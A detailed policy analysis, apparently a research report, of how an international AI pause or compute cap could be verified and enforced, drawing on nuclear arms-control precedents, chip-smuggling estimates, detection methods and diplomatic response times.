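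Gan calls his calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. In the model, every finding is true and public, so governments never argue about an ambiguous one. The leader's own opportunity to cheat stays fixed at 12 months in the main example. If it also shrinks, the date can fall to month 12.4. With the much higher risk of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself.

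The model also treats being overtaken as defeat. In one of its simulations, the follower breaks out immediately and overtakes a leader that waits for the full 36 months, yet the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. Catch-up time also doesn't show how soon either country will reach that level.

### Freezing chips and lowering the limits

In Gan's model, a freeze on chip stocks in both countries would keep catch-up time at about a year for as long as it lasted. A freeze is practicable because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Plan A's economic benefits depend on growing computing power, so its supporters would give up much of what makes the deal attractive.

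Even a perfect freeze on chip stocks would not offset better methods, which reduce the FLOP a run needs. If that number fell threefold each year, a country with 100,000 chips would have to cut its stock to 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two to keep the example run at 145 days.

Another remedy is to lower the limits as methods improve. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect. If methods improve threefold a year, their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to keep the same margin. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the level below which they now require no approval. The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would fall to a single chip in two and a half years. With tenfold yearly progress, these reductions would be needed in about half the time.

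Limits that low become hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before tracking of new chips or monitoring of known sites does. They think outsiders can still find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today, threefold annual progress would cut that to 10,000 in about two years. The proposals they compare set ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a range that threefold annual progress would cover in about six years.

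Governments would also have to agree on when to lower the limits. With estimates from 1.6 to 60, a party that wanted looser rules could find a number to support its case. An agreement could avoid some of this by reversing the default, much as snapback did, so that the limits would fall to a third of their level every year unless the parties voted to keep them. The limits on chips would have to fall too, since a violator would ignore the ceiling on training runs.

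### Deleting weights and restricting research

The proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran deal would also let the authority in charge order the destruction of the strongest permitted model if a more efficient training method leaked. But Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves copies on many chips. A government could delete a model and be unable to prove it. Deletion therefore works better against thieves and smaller states than between two governments that each suspect the other of keeping a copy.

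Restricting research addresses the cause of shrinking warning time that a chip freeze does not. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months requires some research restrictions. Scher and colleagues would allow medium-sized training runs but have inspectors check that they use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Researchers could still move to a country that refuses inspections. Restrictions would also be much less effective if AI systems did the research themselves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this kind of work will be automated relatively early.

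In Gan's model, keeping discoveries from the follower lengthens catch-up time more than moderately slowing the follower's own research. Halving diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which makes it harder to keep discoveries from the follower.

### Paying for a longer agreement

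Halving the cost of monitoring changes the dates the most. It shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement then lasts through month 31.8 of the 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Even with a two-month delay in restarting, the agreement would last until month 25.4.

Gan also proposes that both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months and the last workable date moves to month 25.5. The benefit remains even if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by up to 27%.

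But matched safety research doesn't change the physical timetable. At month 25.5, a secret project would still catch up in less than five and a half months.

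## How long detection would take

Detection delay matters mostly for covert projects and for the secret preparations that may precede an open breakout. Inspectors could probably notice a large violation at a declared data centre within weeks. Researchers have written a good deal about how large a site with undeclared chips must be before outsiders could find it, but much less about how soon they would find it.

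### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA ties its detection deadlines to conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The table compares the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
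| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made every other part of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the calculation also assumes that the state has planned each step to avoid discovery until it has at least one bomb. The goals determine how often inspectors visit.

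When the IAEA checks declared quantities, it plans for a 90% chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) says that in practice the agency puts more weight on accounting for all the material over a year than on meeting the deadlines.

Each detection goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion it covers, so a state that worked faster could have its bomb parts ready before the deadline for detection. Such a goal may still deter a government that fears exposure, but it gives other states almost no warning time.

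### What the goals would be for AI

An AI agreement that copied this rule would allow 30 days to detect a 30-day breakout, six months for a six-month one and five years for a five-year one. To be useful, the detection goal has to be shorter than the breakout time by however long a response takes. If governments need three months to decide and one more to disable the violator's chips, they have to detect a six-month breakout within two months.

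| Breakout time | H100s needed for the example run | Latest useful sign | Average delay for a 90% chance of a sign by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 500,000 | 3 months before the breakout starts | not possible |
| 6 months | 80,000 | end of month 2 | 26 days |
| 5 years | 8,000 | end of month 56 | 2 years |

The last column assumes that signs turn up at random and at a steady rate, as in Gan's model of monitoring.

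No inspection schedule can meet the goal for a 30-day breakout. Governments would have to notice the preparations, or agree on a response beforehand so that they could act faster. If the whole response took only two weeks, a sign of the breakout would be useful up to day 16, and the average detection delay would have to be about a week.

Improving methods would shorten the goal for the five-year breakout. If the operations needed fell threefold each year, the same 8,000 chips could start the run after a year and a half and finish within two and a half years in total. To be useful, a sign would then have to come within about 25 months instead of 56.

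Detection is also difficult because larger projects, which are easier to spot, finish sooner. A cluster of 500,000 chips is hard to overlook but leaves hardly any warning time, while a violator with 8,000 chips needs years, but outsiders could easily miss the site.

### Inspectors and instruments at declared sites

Inspectors could start at declared data centres immediately, if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Anyone who watched the footage daily would notice a large removal within a day or so. Without cameras or visits, a removal could go unrecorded in the MIRI draft's register for up to 90 days, because parties only have to update the register that often.

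It is harder to find out what the chips are computing, since the same chips can serve customers with a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which can keep a record of their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
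- sensors that measure, for instance, how much power the chips use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Once fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It comes from a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer-reviewed.

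Inspectors could use power sensors to help account for computing time. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. They would then compare the declared total with the work the chips could have done with the electricity they used. If inspectors can account for 95% of the time on 100,000 H100s, a violator using only the remaining 5% would need about eight years to complete the example run. If the violator diverted the whole cluster instead, a monthly comparison would expose the diversion within about a month.

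This method could miss small jobs. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s can perform in about 40 minutes. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to know what each job was for.

False alarms would also be common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. If inspectors tested each one monthly and accepted the IAEA's 5% false-alarm rate, they would get about 25 false alarms a month, and a real violation would at first look like one of these.

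### Which tools are ready

Most of the instruments do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether states could verify rules about computation in data centres. It concludes that they could not do so today, but could after five years of serious effort. The report makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and that methods improve quickly.

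The table gives the state of the main tools as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and Baker and colleagues described it.

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | usable now, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | usable with little preparation |
| Limits on the data links between groups of chips | need only minor changes to existing technology |
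| Secure processors added to existing chips | one version perhaps designed and tested in under two years |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | need suitable hardware and a way to analyse the data |
| Trusted computers for repeating jobs | still to be built |
| Security features inside chips | some in common use, but probably too weak against a determined state |

The Oxford answer and the claim that inspectors could start at once concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Harack and colleagues want a state to prove what its chips are doing without revealing military or commercial secrets. This takes new equipment, including a data centre that both sides have checked. Inspectors with full access could do much of the work by hand. If they still had doubts, they could insist that the operator switch the chips off, which is far easier to verify than what a running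 chip computes. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort that makes monitoring known sites workable even with today's technology.

An agreement signed soon would have to rely on more intrusive inspections than one signed in five years. A government might therefore prefer to wait for the equipment rather than open its most sensitive data centres to a rival's inspectors.

### What a register leaves out

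However good the instruments are, they only cover sites that inspectors know about. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, where its inspections concentrated on material that Iraq had declared. It had inspected the country for years before it uncovered the covert weapons programme in 1991, after the Gulf War.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a two-year project, Programme 93+2, to strengthen its inspections. The agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a safeguards booklet from the US Department of Energy. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency more legal authority to look for undeclared activities in states that adopt it. Iran nevertheless built Natanz and Fordow in secret.

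Under a compute cap, inspectors could confirm within weeks that a register was correct by counting chips. To confirm that it was complete, they would have to show that no large stock existed anywhere else.

### Following the chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then check that it reaches a monitored site. They would know the delivery date, so they would notice a missing shipment, probably within weeks.

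This works equally well for small and large numbers of chips, but it can't find chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as H100s and one violator held them, the example run would take about two weeks.

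Smuggling into China gives an idea of how many chips have escaped controls without an agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by each one's likely sales, which gave 700,000. The combined median is a weighted blend of the two.

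The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had discovered between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but two earlier estimates by other analysts are broadly consistent with its own.

Some of the cases show what checks on sales miss. A $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI's count of allegations includes the order's 2,400 chips. In another case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. No court has established where the rest went.

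Public evidence also arrives late. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. That is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so the government detected the diversion sooner than the public record suggests, though probably not soon enough to stop the early shipments.

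Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating under an agreement. China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so dealers advertise them openly and reporters can find them, but a secret state project would not advertise.

As a share of the world's chips, the smuggled stock is about twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to escape tracking. Plan A would trace chips with customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, and help from the Chinese authorities might close the gap. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

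### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centres are conspicuous from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually has cooling towers or large water chillers. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and such cooling equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings with more than 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

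Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single study using public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

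If the violator hides its site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be hard to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats satellite images as a supplement to its six layers, and suggests combining them with documents from companies that supply data centres and inspections of suspicious sites.

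The main advantage of satellites is that they can reveal a site before any training starts there. Suppose a violator spends six months assembling 500,000 H100s and then needs 29 days for the example run. If analysts recognise the site halfway through construction, they have about four months before the run ends, which is just enough for the response assumed above, but they have only about one month if they don't recognise it until the cooling system starts.

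Electricity records can support the images, because data centres use power at a nearly constant rate day and night. But so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States. A national grid operator could investigate unexplained users within a billing period or two, but a foreign government would need the operator's cooperation or have to obtain the data by espionage. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out that economists have used electricity figures to question China's reported growth, but they expect rough power measurements to reveal only large violations.

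Public searches have found far less computing power than governments could declare. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. The case for Plan A, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, was that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Outsiders therefore depend on governments to disclose most sites, and the few that a violator withholds are presumably those it has worked hardest to hide.

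### Training spread over many sites

A violator could train a model across many small sites, none of which would look like a large data centre, though this would be less efficient.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests the draft agreement against training spread across many sites. A researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work at a larger scale than anyone has tried. The draft already banned it, but the original definition of a cluster counted only processing speed and would have left many of the sites unregistered. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

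By the simulator's estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. That would be tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would need to visit them all. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep this secret, given whistleblowers, foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections.

The number of sites makes discovery much more likely, but a single discovery may reveal little, because the agreement allows an office to hold 15 chips. Only evidence that connects the sites would show a violation, and MIRI gives no estimate of how long inspectors would need to find it. The simulator's results also depend on extending trends from small experiments. If distributed training improves faster than expected, the memory limit will have to come down.

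### Spies and defectors

People can reveal a project even if it has no unusual building or power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. Whistleblowers and spies could also report plans, which might give warning before the breakout begins.

Whistleblower programmes have worked well in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Because a state can make it much harder to contact investigators than a bank can, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews in person. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well either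 method would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who understands the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one report within a year is 63%, and the average wait for the first report is a year. With 100 people, the chance is 10% and the average wait is ten years. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the real rate could be lower because a government would choose its staff for loyalty. But a project that lasts for years is much more likely to be reported than a 30-day run, for which even 1,000 people would give only an 8% chance.

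Intelligence agencies can work without volunteers or the other state's consent, but nobody outside them can say how quickly they would find a hidden cluster. Other governments may also find the agencies' evidence hard to check, which would complicate any joint response.

Research is harder to detect than training because a team looking for better methods may need few chips, and its building has no features that reveal the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on such research, including some aimed at covert projects. Its ranking of them by cost and benefit is an informal judgment, so it doesn't show how long detection would take either.

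### Can anyone count AI?

Some critics think verification is hopeless. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy), call it a category error to treat AI like weapons that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein, while an inspector would see no change in the inventory. States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg believe inspections and ceilings cannot work for any of these.

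They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members could ignore them. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, which contains much of the argument about counting.

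The objection is strong against rules about how people use AI and against limits on weights, which anyone can copy, but much weaker against a cap on chips, which are physical objects. Harack and colleagues choose chips as the thing to control because data and algorithms are harder to track.

Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also depends on knowing where chips are. They want strict export controls that extend to chips already sold, and they complain that current enforcement is leaky. If the United States can't track chips well enough to verify a cap, it will also have trouble denying them to China. Export controls do have one advantage, which is that an exporter can refuse a sale without China's cooperation, whereas inspectors need China's permission to enter its data centres. The German example is mostly about a failure to respond, because other governments knew about the violations.

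An article in War on the Rocks describes the computing used for training as moderately transparent. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and once governments have identified them, an agreement could require records of how the chips were used. Future hardware might provide cryptographic proof of that use.

The article draws on the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which governments disagreed over how many inspections were enough. Each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a seismologist's estimate. The governments failed to agree, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Only intrusive inspections could have verified a ban on those.

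Governments negotiating a compute cap would have to make a similar judgment about chips that might remain hidden. If they accept that inspectors could miss 100,000 H100s, they also accept that someone could finish the example run undetected in 145 days.

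## Confirming a violation and deciding what to do

Governments can take years to reach a decision after a credible sign of a violation. The United States took about seven years to respond to Russia's breach of a missile treaty, and about two to settle a dispute over North Korea's plutonium. Either delay would be longer than most of the shorter breakout times calculated for a compute cap. Governments have also decided within days, but only when the evidence was clear and the danger looked immediate.

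### After detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, published "After Detection—What?". Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that detection was only half the problem, because a government tempted to cheat also considers what will happen if it is caught. Even near-certain detection will not deter it if it expects to talk others out of a response, get around the response or bear it.

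Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, discusses four consequences that a violator might face:

- the reaction of world opinion
- the political reaction of the injured country
- military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement
- military and political measures that go further than this

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Roberts (2001) sets out the rest of his argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might give them up to protect policies it cared about more. Restoring the military balance is also a weak deterrent, because a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than without the agreement, while one that escapes detection gains.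 To make cheating not worth the risk, the injured country has to do more than restore the balance, which means paying for more arms and risking a fiercer arms race.

Gan's model of an AI pause has only the weaker kind of penalty, since both countries return to the race when a breakout is discovered. If a country caught cheating got zero instead of the 1.0 units the race is worth, his formula would require about a third less monitoring to deter cheating.

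Iklé also gave reasons why the injured side might not respond at all. The public, at home and in allied countries, has to see its evidence as authoritative and impartial. Some citizens will oppose any military measure because it raises the risk of nuclear war. International organisations can help sustain the will to punish a violator, but the violator can exploit their weaknesses.

### Forty years of practice

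By 2001 governments had many more ways to respond to a violation than Iklé had foreseen. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, several with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the court of last resort. Yet Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance, except where its regime had changed, as in Russia. Some of the new bodies mostly received complaints without resolving them. An American defence secretary compared the US–Soviet commission on compliance to a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept.

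Doubt about evidence turned out to be a bigger problem than Iklé expected. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration persuaded so few governments that many of America's friends stopped trusting its handling of evidence. The Clinton administration later failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that other governments must sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing a violator.

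Allies also differ in how much a breach threatens them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. The Security Council was united on Iraq at first, but some permanent members came to value renewed oil trade more than disarmament.

This affects who would join a response to an AI breakout. If governments see the danger as a military advantage for the violator, the violator's rivals will care most and distant countries may stay out. If they believe, as MIRI does, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, every country has a reason to act. But that belief depends on a contested argument about technology, and a government that wanted to stay out could easily dispute it.

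### Time to know or time to act

American law has a standard for how early a warning should come. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country that wants to extract plutonium from fuel supplied by the United States needs American consent. Officials must judge whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, and they must give the most weight to whether the United States would get "timely warning", which means learning of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

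The phrase can mean that Washington finds out before the bomb exists, which requires only that warning time be above zero. It can also mean that Washington finds out early enough to prevent the bomb, which requires warning time to cover both decision time and effect time. The Senate's report on the bill supports this stronger reading, since it called for enough notice for an adequate diplomatic response. The IAEA's detection goals do not reliably satisfy even the weaker reading.

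The dispute was most intense over Japan. In an agreement signed in 1987, the Reagan administration gave Japan long-term consent to extract plutonium, partly because of Japan's good record. Critics replied that a good record does not lengthen the time between an alarm and a bomb. The administration had a point, since a trustworthy country is less likely to cheat, but only the critics addressed warning time. Negotiators of a compute cap could likewise substitute trust for warning time if they allowed trusted countries larger unmonitored stocks of chips.

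### Two slow decisions

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to American officials, Russia first tested a missile that broke the treaty, the 9M729, in 2008. By the end of 2011, they had concluded there was a compliance problem. The Obama administration raised the problem with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014.

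Russia had made the tests hard to interpret. According to Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a breach unless analysts connected the two. A forbidden AI project would be similarly hard to recognize if it were divided into jobs that each resembled permitted work.

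Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations, and by early 2017 it had deployed the missile. NATO did not fully endorse the American finding until December 2018, when the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested its own ground-launched missile, with a range the treaty had banned. This was restoration in Iklé's sense, but Russia kept its missiles.

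North Korea's case moved faster because inspectors were in the country. North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992, and within months the agency's samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, and on 11 May the Security Council passed a resolution that only urged North Korea to cooperate.

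North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but talks dragged on. In May 1994 it began unloading fuel from its reactor. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and unloading it destroyed much of the evidence inspectors needed to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made before. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered military action. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, negotiators signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors.

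| Stage | INF Treaty | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First credible sign | by the end of 2011 | second half of 1992 |
| Formal challenge | May 2013 | February 1993 |
| Public finding of a breach | July 2014 | April 1993 |
| Main decision | February 2019 | October 1994 |
| From sign to decision | about 7 years | about 2 years |

More evidence would not have saved most of this time. By July 2014 Washington had made up its mind about the missile, and it spent the next four and a half years hoping to change Russia's behaviour and persuading its allies. In the Korean case, Roberts writes, many people saw the Agreed Framework as the only alternative to a war that China and Russia would not support, and Beijing had ruled out sanctions. But the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea's leaders.

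Governments can act much faster, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October 1962, President Kennedy learned of them two days later, and he announced a naval blockade on 22 October. The photographs were unambiguous, the missiles would soon be ready to fire, and the United States could act without anyone's permission. A compute-cap violation might meet none of these conditions. Chips look the same whatever they compute, and experts would probably disagree about how close the project was to danger.

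### What each diplomatic step takes

A government that suspects a breakout would normally begin with a private challenge. This lets the other side explain a harmless anomaly, or stop a prohibited project, without public humiliation. It also gives a violator time to move chips, delete records or speed up. A challenge can also lead a violator to continue its breakout openly. Thirty-one days after the IAEA's demand, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

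Demands for inspection need strict deadlines, because a training run can be short. The Iran deal's 24-day limit for access to suspicious sites would cover more than four-fifths of the 29-day example run. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the whole process can take five days. A state can get as little as 12 hours' notice that inspectors are arriving, and must let them into the disputed site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. But no party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because no state wanted to risk making a public accusation that proved wrong.

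Sharing intelligence can be the slowest step. American officials briefed NATO on the Russian missile in January 2014, nearly five years before the alliance endorsed their conclusion. Agencies hesitate to reveal their sources, and allies are reluctant to rely on evidence they cannot check. Governments could save months by giving security clearances to a small group of foreign specialists beforehand.

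A joint technical finding would be more credible, because inspectors from several countries could examine the same records and repeat a sample of the computations. In North Korea's case, 11 months passed between the declaration and the board's finding. An emergency meeting is easy to call but may achieve little. The Security Council, for example, took 40 days to agree on an appeal.

Governments can also offer the violator a chance to return to compliance by a deadline. Four months passed between Carter's visit to North Korea and the Agreed Framework. In an AI case, the violator might return its chips to monitored sites, stop the run and accept extra inspections. But it would keep what its researchers had learned, and perhaps hidden copies of the weights, so its next breakout would take less time than its first.

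No agreement has tested these steps on AI. The table compares the precedents with deadlines that an ambitious compute-cap agreement might set. The deadlines are illustrative and assume that governments have already prepared staff and procedures.

| Step | Precedent | Time it took | Illustrative deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | United States and Russia, until the public accusation | 14 months | 3 days |
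| Inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention, on paper | 5 days | 5 days |
| Shared intelligence | NATO and the Russian missile | nearly 5 years | alongside the other steps |
| Joint technical finding | IAEA in North Korea | 11 months | 14 days |
| Emergency meeting | Security Council on North Korea | 40 days | 2 days |
| Offer to return to compliance | Carter's visit to the Agreed Framework | 4 months | 7 days |

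Taken one after another, these deadlines add up to 31 days. A violator with 500,000 H100s would have finished the example run by then. One with 100,000 would need 145 days, so if the first sign came on day 60, governments would have 54 days left after the 31 days for their response to take effect.

They could have the operator of a declared site switch off the suspected chips during the inquiry, so that the 31 days would use up no warning time. At a hidden site, this works only after someone has found the site.

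### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues put an Executive Council in charge of their proposed agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Other states with great power or special leverage over AI could join later. They would keep the council small so that fewer governments have to agree on any change. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, and intelligence agencies could combine their information with inspections at suspicious sites.

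Under the draft, enforcement begins with ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans and, if needed, extends to disrupting the development of superintelligence. These measures apply to countries both inside and outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues believe that if the two powers were both seriously worried about superintelligence, a coalition they led could bring other developers in or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

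That is plausible against a smaller country, because Washington and Beijing could decide together in days. It is much less plausible when one accuses the other, since the accused would hold half the seats on the council. The draft's main safeguard is that each may verify compliance independently, to its own satisfaction. In a dispute between the two, the most dangerous case, decision time would depend less on the council than on how quickly the accusing government trusted its own evidence and was willing to act alone.

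Russia and the United States argued for years about a missile's range. Under the draft's presumption about intent, a government would only have to prove that a forbidden run was taking place, not what it was for.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun building a way to discuss AI emergencies, though not treaty violations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the countries' first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

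China published almost the same text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

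Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to carry notices of accidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings mentioned an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

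Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

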